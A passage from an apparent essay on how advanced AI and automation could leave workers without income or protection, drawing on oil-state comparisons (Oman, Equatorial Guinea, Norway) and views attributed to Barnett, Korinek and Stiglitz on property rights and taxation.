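Governments also tend to limit transfers to people in their own countries. If most of the profits went to companies in the United States and China, a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to robots would have no claim on the taxes those companies paid. The poorer half of adults own only about 2% of the world's wealth, so they couldn't rely on investments either.

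Governments would also have less reason to look after their citizens. They now need workers to pay taxes, and workers can strike. Oil states show what can happen when most of a government's money comes from other sources. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Both countries were autocracies, so oil money alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the income.

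Savings and land protect their owners only as long as courts enforce property rights. Barnett expects people to live comfortably on investments, welfare and charity even if wages collapse, but warns that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that people could keep enforcing their rights against far more intelligent AI systems, any more than a two-year-old could against adults. Small farmers without formal title to their land could lose it much sooner, to a company or an official who wanted it for a solar farm. People who own nothing depend on a government strong enough to tax the machines' owners, and willing to do so even when it no longer needs anyone else's work.
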